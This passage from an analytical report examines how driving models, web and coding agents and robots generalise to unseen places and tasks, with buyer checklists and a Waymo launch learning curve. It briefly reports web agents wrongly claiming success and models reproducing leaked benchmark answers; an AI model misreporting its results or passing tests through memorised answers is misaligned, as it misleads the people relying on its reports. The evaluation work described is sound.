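These figures suggest that most of the adaptation to a new country can happen within months. They don't show how well the adapted system drives, because Wayve reports relative improvements, not failure rates. If a safety driver had to take over every half mile at first, a 40-fold improvement would mean a takeover every 20 miles, which is still far too often to remove the driver. Reaching "British level" doesn't show that the cars can drive unsupervised either, since Wayve's cars in Britain had safety drivers too.

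Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes drives in 90 cities in 90 days with one model and no retraining or other local adjustment. The company's test cars had never driven autonomously in 62% of the cities, but it lacked any data for only 14%, or about 13 cities. For another 47%, it had a little data from carmakers and other partners. The drives totaled more than 10,000 hours, all under human supervision, and Wayve did not publish how often the supervisors stepped in.

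By February 2026 the number of cities had passed 500, according to a statement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website. Yet when Wayve and Uber launched rides in London, Wayve's home city, Wayve (2026) described them as "supervised". The number of cities is good evidence that the model generalises, but it is little help in predicting how soon the model can drive without supervisors. The record of commercial launches can help predict that.

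### A checklist for a test on new places

- **Hold out whole areas.** Keep entire districts or cities out of training, then measure the distance from each test scene to the nearest training drive. In the NAVSIMv1 comparison, the advantage of familiar places disappeared beyond about 5 metres, but neighbouring streets can share a style of junction, so a different city is a harder test.
- **Count all the data.** Partners' recordings, maps and simulated practice can all make a place familiar. Ask about each separately.
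- **Use the same scenes for both versions.** Compare a version that knows the place with one that doesn't. If the company won't train a second version, test the current one on its first day in a new city, before it collects any local data.
- **Include a baseline that can't recognise places.** If it loses as much as the real system, the new places may just be harder.
- **Let the car drive for minutes in traffic that reacts.** Add things that memory would get wrong, such as a parked lorry or a closed lane.
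- **Ask for failures and hours.** An average score can hide a doubling of complete failures, and a multiple without a starting rate can't go into a forecast.
- **Use several cities, and let someone other than the developer choose them.** A thousand scenes from Pittsburgh are still only one new city.
- **Record the results before and after adaptation.** Note what the adaptation used, including hours of driving, maps, computing and staff time.
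- **Retire places after use.** Once engineers have fixed the failures they found on a street, it belongs to the training set.

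## Testing agents and robots on tasks they have not seen

For a car, the main difference in a new place is the streets. A task for an agent or a robot can be new in more ways, because its wording, setting, tools and goal can each differ from those in training. Testers can change one of these at a time, which gives four held-out tests, roughly in order of difficulty.

| What is new | Example for the invoice agent | What a drop in success suggests |
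|---|---|---|
| The wording | Staff write "book this bill" instead of "enter this invoice" | The agent depends on familiar phrasing. A standard request form may be enough to fix this. |
| The website or codebase | A supplier's portal with unfamiliar menus | Part of the pilot's success came from knowing the site. Each new site will need some preparation. |
| The tools | A different accounting program | The agent learned habits for particular tools and pays too little attention to their descriptions. It may fail at new sites, and again after updates at the old one. |
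| The kind of task | Chasing customers who pay late | The agent learned one job. The pilot is weak evidence about any other, which needs a pilot of its own. |

As with the driving models, a lower score on new tasks may only mean that those tasks are harder. The best tests therefore change one thing and keep the rest of the task the same.

### The same task in other words

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had a language model rewrite the descriptions of software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. The model paraphrased and reordered each description and dropped incidental details, and a second model checked that nothing essential was missing. With the rewritten descriptions, GPT-5.1 still fixed 44.6% of the faults and GPT-5.4-mini still fixed 46.8%. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 70.8%, which could be chance.

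Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording hurt performance more on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, possibly because a coding agent can look in the code to clarify an unclear description, while an airline's agent has less to check a customer's request against. A buyer can test at little expense whether rewording hurts an agent's performance by asking staff in the second office to write out twenty of the first office's requests in their own words.

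### A new website

By early 2025, the makers of two web agents, OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave both agents a new test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, and had people judge every run. Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Browser Use 30%, although their reported WebVoyager scores had been similar.

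WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and many of its tasks are easy. A crude program that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic grader, a language model, also passed many runs in which the agent had wrongly reported success. The lower scores therefore reflect harder tasks and stricter grading as well as new sites.

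The results by difficulty help separate these causes. On tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, Operator succeeded 83% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90% of the time. Unfamiliar sites alone seem to have lowered these two agents' success rates only a little, and longer tasks lowered them much more. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

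A redesign can also make a familiar website new to an agent. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, a 2023 test, and found that 47% were no longer possible or no longer worked in the recorded way.

The scores date quickly. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a best result of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, from GPT-5 running in SeeAct. SeeAct, a scaffold built for web tasks, had reached 30.7% with an older model in the test by Xue and colleagues. OpenAI had trained Operator specifically to use a browser, which may explain its higher score. Much stronger models have appeared since, so buyers should check current scores, but the reasons WebVoyager made agents look better than they were could apply to any test.

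### When the answers are in the training data

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. The original fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Often the hidden tests rejected correct fixes. If all 82 were impossible, an agent with no inside knowledge could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

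GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called *edit_only*, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it got the parameter from later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact problem text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier.

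The research group Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the test's problems had errors. It now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some of these have tests loose enough to pass an incomplete fix, so flaws can raise a score as well as lower it. Developers have since built other coding tests, such as FrontierCode.

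### A familiar codebase in disguise

Buyers mostly want an agent for private code that no model has been trained on. To estimate how much of an agent's score on public code would carry over to such code, Chen and colleagues disguised the 12 projects. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently throughout each project, so *QuerySet* might become *LedgerSuite*. They also reordered definitions and rewrote the code around each fault, then ran the projects' own tests to check that each program still behaved as before, including the fault.

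| Model | Original code | Renamed only | All changes, including reworded descriptions | Increase in text read, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 161% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 255% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 254% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 136% |

(The Gemini model had only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leaked answers, which may be why it lost the most.)

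Renaming caused most of the drop in performance for all three models tested on it. The agents also read more than twice as much text, and in the two models whose actions the researchers analysed, over 80% of the extra steps were spent navigating the code. On one fault in Django, a web framework, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and produced the same fix. A company that compared only success rates at two sites would miss this kind of extra work.

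The disguise might also make code harder to work with. To check this, the team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 faults newer than the model, whose repairs it could not have trained on. It fixed 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. This is only weak evidence that the disguise adds no difficulty, because a loss in the same proportion as before would have been four or five faults, which chance could hide. The change in how much text the model read is more informative. The disguise increased reading by 22% on the new faults and 255% on the old ones, which suggests that most of the extra reading on the old faults came from hiding features of the code that the model recognised.

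Tests on disguised code may also understate the problem, because a model trained repeatedly on Django's code may still recognise its structure under other names. It can't do that with a company's private code.

### New tools

Agents often reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer sets of tools using a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, monitored remote MCP servers for three months and found that the share working fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had changed or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

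To measure the effect on agents, the team wrote 201 tasks, each with about 26 tools to choose from and about four tool calls to make. A language model then edited the tools as real developers do, for example by adding a tool, changing the information a tool needs or rewriting its description. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing unneeded tools made almost no difference. An update to the first office's accounting program could therefore make the invoice agent perform worse even before it reaches a second office.

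Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, designed tests that help show why an agent fails with a changed tool:

- They gave a tool a meaningless name such as *Tool_2A3D*, so that the agent had to read the description to know what it did.
- They kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool.
- They changed what a tool does, for example from multiplying a number by 0.5 to multiplying it by 0.1.

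The researchers trained one small model in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learned to copy worked examples. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempted tasks and was rewarded for correct answers. Both versions became almost perfect in the original setting but got worse when conditions changed. The version that copied examples kept using familiar tool names and sequences of steps. The version trained with rewards interpreted the descriptions better, but it was poor at recognising when the available tools could not solve a task. That makes sense, since training had never rewarded it for declining to answer.

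### A new kind of task

An agent can improve greatly at one job while hardly improving at others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model in one of five simulated environments, then tested it in all five.

| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
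|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions that need a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household jobs described in text) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in others, but results varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both reward good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the agent had learned to rely on this list, which WebShop does not provide.

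Harder tasks of the same kind were much less of a problem. Training the model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A pilot on simple invoices may therefore be better evidence about complicated invoices than about chasing late payers, even if chasing late payers looks easier.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. The other study found small gains instead, perhaps because its models had a different starting point. The Meta team started with models that had already had some training in environments later used as unseen ones, so there was more to forget.

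Their results also give reason not to judge how well training will carry over to a new task by how similar the tasks look. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than training on household jobs did, although the household jobs look far more like laboratory work. Training carried over better from environments that gave the agent more information to sort through and required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training also improved its performance in other environments.

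Both teams used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained most of them in one environment at a time. The leading companies train much larger models on many kinds of tasks, so their agents may not see gains and losses of the same size. But a vendor that tunes a general model heavily for one customer's pilot is doing something similar, and could make the model worse at the next customer's work.

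### Robots in rearranged scenes and new homes

Many household and factory robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, and several score above 90%.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and the high scores collapsed. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after the testers replaced the target with an unrelated object. The paper concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation of fixed patterns in the training set. A robot arm that works perfectly for a week at one of a buyer's workbenches may therefore fail when the parts are moved.

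A newer test, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), compares each model's score with what the same model scored under normal conditions, using the same software for both. This makes it easier to tell a fragile model from one that was weak to begin with.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed in 2025 that broader training can greatly reduce this problem. Its model π0.5 controlled wheeled robots with arms that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where they had never been. The company trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes, up to about 100, and tested them in homes outside the training set. Performance rose with the number of homes, and at about 100 it came close to the performance of a comparison model also trained on data from the test homes. By that point, adding data from the test homes gave little further advantage.

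Most of the training examples came from sources other than homes, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web, and versions trained without this material did much worse. The robots still made mistakes in new homes. The experiment shows that a robot can lose most of its dependence on familiar rooms, but one that does equally well in old and new homes may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised in either.

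### More tools, more databases, more worlds

Training in varied environments helps software agents too. *Agent-World* (2026) trained agents in 10 to 1,978 simulated environments and tested them on four kinds of tool use. The average score was 18.4% without this training and 38.5% with all 1,978 environments. On web search, the score rose from 7% to 47%. Most of the improvement came with the first 500 environments.

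Training in more environments usually also means training on more data, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple separated the two effects in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) by training 849 models on different combinations of tools, databases and tasks. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding more tasks.

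A buyer can apply this when judging a vendor's experience. Ten thousand invoices from one office and 200 from each of 50 offices are the same amount of data, but the second set is probably much better preparation for a new office.

How well an agent handles new tasks also depends on what it learned in training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world, where they could not rely on facts they already knew. The agents did about as well in a newly invented world and only slightly worse in one ten times as large, so they had learned how to search, not just memorised the first world's facts.

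In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), agents trained on attempts that included corrections of their own mistakes became more capable and more reliable on new kinds of task. On 179 tasks from families outside the training data, their success rate on single runs rose from 54.3% to 62.9%. Their average pass^k, the chance that every repeated run succeeds, rose from 43.6% to 54.5%.

### Doing a new task safely

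An agent that can do a new task may still do it unsafely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this problem is partly inherent to safety, because the rule linking a task to safe conduct can be more complicated than the rule linking it to success.

When a drone flies directly to a chosen point, moving the point a metre to the left hardly changes the route. But if there is a forbidden zone in the way, the same move may switch the safe route from one side of the zone to the other. A drone that has learned a few direct routes can average them to estimate the ones in between, but averaging a route to the left of the zone with one to the right gives a route straight through it.

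The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of a change in a rule's output to the change in its input. When the constant is high, similar tasks can need very different behaviour, so examples of one task are a poorer guide to the next.

The researchers proved a result for a simple class of control systems. With only one variable, such a system follows

next error = *a* × error + *b* × correction + *d* × disturbance

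The task specifies how much errors matter compared with the effort of correcting them. An ordinary controller chooses the corrections that work best on average, while a safe one chooses corrections for the worst disturbances. If *b* and the cost of a correction are both 1, then by the theorem the safe controller's Lipschitz constant is at least 1/(6|*a*|) times the ordinary controller's. When *a* is 0.05, so that errors fade quickly by themselves, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. When *a* is 0.2, the bound is 0.83, which is too low to show that the safe controller is more sensitive. The theorem applies only to systems in which errors fade fairly fast (here, |*a*| below about 0.26). But in simulations the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

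Two more experiments tested whether the same thing happens with learned agents. In one, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets by imitating a teacher. In the other, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model learned to work with customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. The ordinary GPT-5.2 teacher just did the tasks, while the safe one was also instructed to follow extra rules, such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The error in the table measures how far the learner's actions were from its teacher's, on a different scale in each experiment.

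| Experiment | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On the customer-record tasks used in training, the learner copied both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, its error rose by 7% when it copied the ordinary teacher and by 57% when it copied the safe one. A company that checked safety only on the pilot's own tasks would have seen almost no sign of this problem.

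The paper acknowledges that it studied only learning by imitation, and that the theorem covers preparing for disturbances but not avoiding forbidden zones. The measured error includes harmless differences between the learner and its teacher, so it is not a count of accidents. The Llama model is also tiny by current standards. GPT-5.2 was good enough to serve as the safe teacher after simply receiving the rules in writing, which suggests that a large model may not need examples of each task to behave safely.

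Other software can also enforce some rules, whatever the agent does. If the accounting program blocks every payment that lacks a manager's approval, the invoice agent can't skip the approval on any task, familiar or new. This works for rules that someone can state in advance and a program can check, but less well for judgements such as whether a supplier's change of bank details looks suspicious.

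For those judgements, the buyer has to test how the agent behaves on new tasks and count that separately from whether it completes them. If the agent completes 90 of 100 new tasks but ignores a suspicious detail in 20 of the 90, its safe success rate is 70%.

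## Measuring how much work each new city or route takes

Held-out tests show how well a system performs when it is first used in a new place or on a new task. A forecaster also needs to know how much more work is needed before the system can run there unsupervised, and whether each new site takes less work than the last. Staff hours would be the best measure, but companies seldom publish them. Launch dates are public, though, and Waymo has now opened in enough cities for the dates to show a pattern.

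### Four dates for every city

Waymo enters a city in stages. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel. Then they drive without one and carry only employees. Later Waymo invites people from a waiting list, and finally it lets anyone with the app order a ride.

Counts of Waymo's cities differ mainly because people count different stages. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gives a total of 14 on 1 September, covering every city with public riders. Only ten of these were open to everyone, and in the rest Waymo still chose who could ride. The blogger Mario Herger published two other totals the same day. His *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (2026) counts 15 fleets, probably because he included Las Vegas, where the cars did not yet carry the public. His *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with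 a commercial service, perhaps leaving out San Antonio. Waymo had launched there and then paused, according to 蕃新聞's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the Las Vegas launch.

On 14 September, Las Vegas became the 15th city where Waymo carried public riders. Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone on 14 October, bringing the number of cities where anyone can ride to 13. Denver and Las Vegas were still invitation-only that month.

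Waymo's own wording can also blur the stages. In July it wrote of "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app", but going by the dates of its launch posts, there were eight such cities at the time.

In the table, "driverless" means nobody sits behind the wheel, and "public riders" are people who rode in such cars. A dash marks a missing date.

| City | First testing | First driverless | First public riders | Open to all | Months from driverless to open |
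|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | Oct 2017 | 2019 | 8 Oct 2020 | 36 |
| San Francisco | 2009 | Mar 2022 | 2022 | 25 Jun 2024 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | 20 |
| Austin | 2015, again from 2023 | Mar 2024 | 4 Mar 2025 | 4 Mar 2025 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 2024 | – | 24 Jun 2025 | 24 Jun 2025 | – |
| Miami | Early 2025 | Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 5 |
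| Orlando | 2025 | Dec 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 4.5 |
| Dallas | May 2025 | Dec 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 4 Aug 2026 | 8 |
| Houston | May 2025 | Dec 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 20 Aug 2026 | 8.5 |
| San Antonio | 2025 | Dec 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 10.5 |
| Nashville | Early 2025 | Feb 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 25 Jun 2026 | 4.5 |
| San Diego | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 3 |
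| Tampa | – | Jul 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 3 |
| Denver | Autumn 2025 | Jul 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | Not by October | More than 3 |
| Las Vegas | Early 2025 | Jul 2026 | 14 Sep 2026 | Not by October | More than 3 |

The later dates in each row are the most reliable because Waymo announces them. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) introduced four cities at once on 24 February, and *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) announced that Miami and Orlando were open to everyone. Many of the driverless dates could be wrong by a few weeks, which matters for San Diego but very little for Phoenix.

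Houston's "open to all" service also covers only part of the city. In October 2026 the service area was about 50 square miles, home to roughly 308,000 people in a city of more than two million. Phoenix opened in 2020 with an area of about the same size, so comparing the two is fair.

### Which stages got shorter

The time from a city's first driverless car to a service open to everyone fell from three years in Phoenix to three months in San Diego and Tampa, but not steadily. Houston took nearly twice as long as Miami, and San Antonio took even longer.

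Waymo shortened its launches mostly in the stage after the specialist leaves the car. In Phoenix, it ran cars without a driver for about two years before letting the public ride in them. In Miami, it waited two months. In the three cities that opened on 1 September, it went from employee rides to public rides in less than two months, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*.

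Waymo's testing with specialists in the car, the stage before driverless operation, has not clearly become shorter since 2025. In Dallas and Houston, testing began around May 2025 and the specialists were gone by early December, a period Electrek put at six to seven months. Miami took most of a year. In Nashville, testing began in early 2025, according to TechYes' *Waymo is live in nashville* (2026), and driverless operation began about a year later, in February 2026, according to NTD's *Waymo Goes Fully Autonomous in Nashville* (2026). Denver's cars arrived in autumn 2025, as Waymo had announced that September, and drove with specialists for about nine months.

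How long a city took depends on the start date used. San Diego took six months counting from January 2026, when testing began, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America*. Counting from a year earlier, when Waymo named San Diego and Las Vegas as the first stops on a tour of cities where it would try out its cars, both took about 18 months. The start date matters even more for Austin and San Francisco, because Google's cars were driving in both cities years before anyone planned a taxi service.

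A forecaster comparing sites therefore has to use the same starting point for each. The first day without a specialist is a good one, because it's a definite event and the company has to be fairly sure of its system to allow it. But starting there leaves out the testing, where a car that adapts badly would lose the most time.

### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. The same rule can describe launches:

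T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is the time the *n*th site takes, T(1) is the time the first one took, and *b* measures how fast the time falls. Each doubling of the number of sites multiplies the time by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0, every site takes as long as the first. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling cuts the time by 29%, and if it is 1, each doubling halves it.

Two sites are enough for a first estimate. Phoenix took 36 months and Nashville, the eleventh city to go driverless, took 4.5, so Nashville was eight times as fast. Dividing ln 8 by ln 11 gives a *b* of 0.87, which means the time falls by 45% each time the number of cities doubles.

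Either city could be unusual, though, so it's better to use them all. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

ln T(n) = ln T(1) − *b* × ln *n*

The exponent *b* is the downward slope of a line fitted to ln *T* against ln *n*. For the 12 cities in the table with a finished time, numbered in the order they went driverless, *b* is about 0.95, which means *T* has roughly halved with each doubling of *n*.

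A curve that fits the past may still forecast badly, so we can check this one against later launches. A line fitted in the spring of 2025 would have used data from four cities and had a *b* of 0.74. It predicts 6 to 10 months for the later launches. The eight that have finished since then took 3 to 10.5 months, and six were quicker than predicted. For four data points, that is a decent forecast and much better than assuming the next city would take 12 months, as Austin did, although it was poor at predicting which city would be slow.

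Parallel launches distort the curve. Five cities went driverless within a few weeks of one another in late 2025. Numbering them from six to ten implies that the tenth launch benefited from experience in the ninth, but all five started with the same experience. Giving all five the number 6, and the four July 2026 cities the number 12, raises *b* to about 1.06. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a company that opened most of its sites at once.

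Parallel launches also compete for the same people and cars. Suppose a team can open four cities one after another in three months each, finishing in a year. If it starts all four together, each might take six months, so the whole job takes half as long. T(n) has doubled, which makes the team look less efficient even though it finished sooner. Measuring launches finished per year, or staff hours per launch, avoids this mistake.

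A more serious weakness of the curve is that it includes only launches that happened. In August 2025 Waymo named Miami, Washington and Dallas as its next cities. InsideEVs listed those three, Nashville and London as places where the company planned to launch by the end of 2026. By October 2026 Miami, Dallas and Nashville were open to everyone, but Washington and London had no public riders. Waymo began driving its cars by hand around Sacramento in February 2026 and had not opened there by October. A forecaster should record each unopened city as taking at least the number of months elapsed so far, because leaving these cities out makes expansion look faster and more certain than it is.

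### Why did launches get faster?

Waymo's explanation starts with its driving system. *Safe, Routine, Ready*, the company's announcement of the five driverless starts of late 2025, describes a "generalizable Driver" that Waymo compares with a proven baseline in each new city. Engineers then refine the system for local peculiarities, which are "becoming fewer with every city". If so, later cities should keep getting easier, at least while they resemble earlier ones.

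In the same announcement, Waymo also mentions an operational playbook, which is a different explanation, though the company doesn't separate the two. In Phoenix, Waymo had to work out everything for the first time, from depots to the training of fire crews. By 2026 it had done all this many times and could hand some of it to others. In Nashville, for example, Lyft cleans, maintains and charges the cars. A better routine would shorten launches even if the cars drove no better than before.

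The third candidate is money and friendlier rules. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, which pays for cars and depots in several cities at once. Florida has few requirements for robotaxi companies, and the Miami Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* says that the Miami service is "not subject to routine regulation" by any government agency. In a February 2026 interview, summarised in Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, a Waymo co-chief executive said that going from mapping a city to paid rides could take a matter of months, but much longer where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis.

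Comparing cities helps to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of delay. San Diego and Tampa went driverless at about the same time, received their first riders on the same day and opened to everyone on the same day, although San Diego faced stricter rules. Florida is permissive, while California requires several permits, and San Diego's regional transit board voted to ask the state for local control over driverless cars. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported the last approval only in August. Strict rules therefore need not slow a launch once a company has its state permits, though it will have helped that Waymo secured California's permission in November 2025 to drive as far south as the Mexican border. Waiting for a state permit can slow a launch considerably. In San Francisco, Waymo applied for its final permit in December 2022 and received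 it in August 2023, so the wait took up eight of the 27 months.

The same company began carrying riders in Orlando and San Antonio on the same day, with the same software, procedures and funding. It opened to everyone in Orlando seven weeks later but took nearly eight months in San Antonio, so whatever caused the delay was local. The curve can't show such differences between cities, and a forecast for a single city should have a much wider range than a forecast for the average of ten.

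Axios explains the invitation stage mostly by supply. Waymo lets riders in gradually until it has added enough cars and scaled up charging, service and maintenance. If that is right, much of the time between the first riders and open service reflects how quickly the company can put cars and chargers in place, and is little guide to how well the cars drive.

The stages that shrank most came after the driving system had passed its test, so the dates fit a better routine and more money at least as well as they fit a better driving system. But a driving system that generalises also helps, because its record in one city counts as evidence in the next. Waymo waited two years in Phoenix partly because nobody had a record of driverless miles to rely on, and by February 2026 it had over 200 million of them. It still needed a year of testing in Miami. Franklin Trujillo, who directs Waymo's commercialisation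 programmes, told CBS News that the company had spent that year training its cars in local conditions, including heavy rain (*Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida*, 2026).

Waymo has the figures that would settle the matter. A buyer with a contract to offer could ask for them city by city.

| Figure for each city | If the driver generalises better | If the routine is better | If money or rules are easier |
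|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per mile in the first week, before any local tuning | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Miles with a specialist before the first driverless trip | Falls | Falls a little | Unchanged |
| Staff hours on depots, training and rider support | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Days spent waiting for cars, chargers or permits | Unchanged | Falls a little | Falls |

The first row is the most important one to get. It is also the best guide to places unlike those already on the list, such as London, where Waymo's cars will have to drive on the left, or Minneapolis in January, where more money won't help a car that can't see the lane under the snow.

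With small changes, the table also applies to software. For the invoice agent, the first row would be the share of bills a clerk has to correct in the first week at a new office, before the vendor adjusts anything. The last row would be the number of days spent waiting for passwords and a security review.

### A million rides a week

When Waymo opened its four cities in February 2026, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. Fortune reported in mid-November that it was giving more than half a million. The exact figure could be well above that, but Waymo would probably have to nearly double its weekly rides in six weeks to reach a million.

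The number of cities Waymo served grew much faster than its number of rides. It was open to the public in five cities at the start of the year and 15 by mid-September. In February it gave over 400,000 rides a week. According to Hubbard, California reached a record 357,000 rides a week in September, after a slow summer. If Waymo's total was then close to half a million, California still supplied about 70% of it, and a dozen cities elsewhere shared the rest.

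The number of cars explains most of this. In February, a fleet of 3,000 gave about 133 rides per car per week. In the autumn, some 4,000 cars gave at least 125 each. At those rates, a million rides a week would take 7,500 to 8,000 cars. Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). That would be enough to reach a million weekly rides at the autumn rate, and twice the fleet it had in October. The company had borrowed $5 billion the month before to pay for expansion.

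So the shortfall, if there is one, will be mainly a shortage of vehicles and of places to charge them. It doesn't show that the cars failed to adapt to Dallas or Tampa. Anyone writing a forecast should treat the number of sites and the amount of work done at them as separate questions, because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. (The freeway ban of November affects both, since trips that would have used a freeway now take longer.)

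### Cruise's quick expansion

Cruise once looked better than Waymo if judged only by launch dates. It opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022 and began charging for them that June. In September its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said Cruise would enter Phoenix and Austin by the end of the year, and in December it gave its first driverless rides in both. Cruise therefore took about three months to go from announcement to riders in its second and third cities, though each service was small and ran only at night. By the autumn of 2023 it had added Houston and was testing in several other cities.

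On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it normally did after a minor crash, and dragged her about six metres.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were, and that officials had not learned of the dragging from Cruise. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that its staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, without telling them what it showed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and Vogt resigned. A year later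 the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine.

General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited growing competition and the time and money that scaling would take.

Cruise's problems began with a technical fault, which engineers repaired with an update. Loss of trust did far more damage. Regulators who might have accepted a recall suspended the permits when they concluded that Cruise had not been open with them. Loss of trust also led the company to halt operations in Texas and Arizona, where nobody had ordered it to. Its parent company, which had already spent $10 billion, then ended the program rather than pay for several more years without income.

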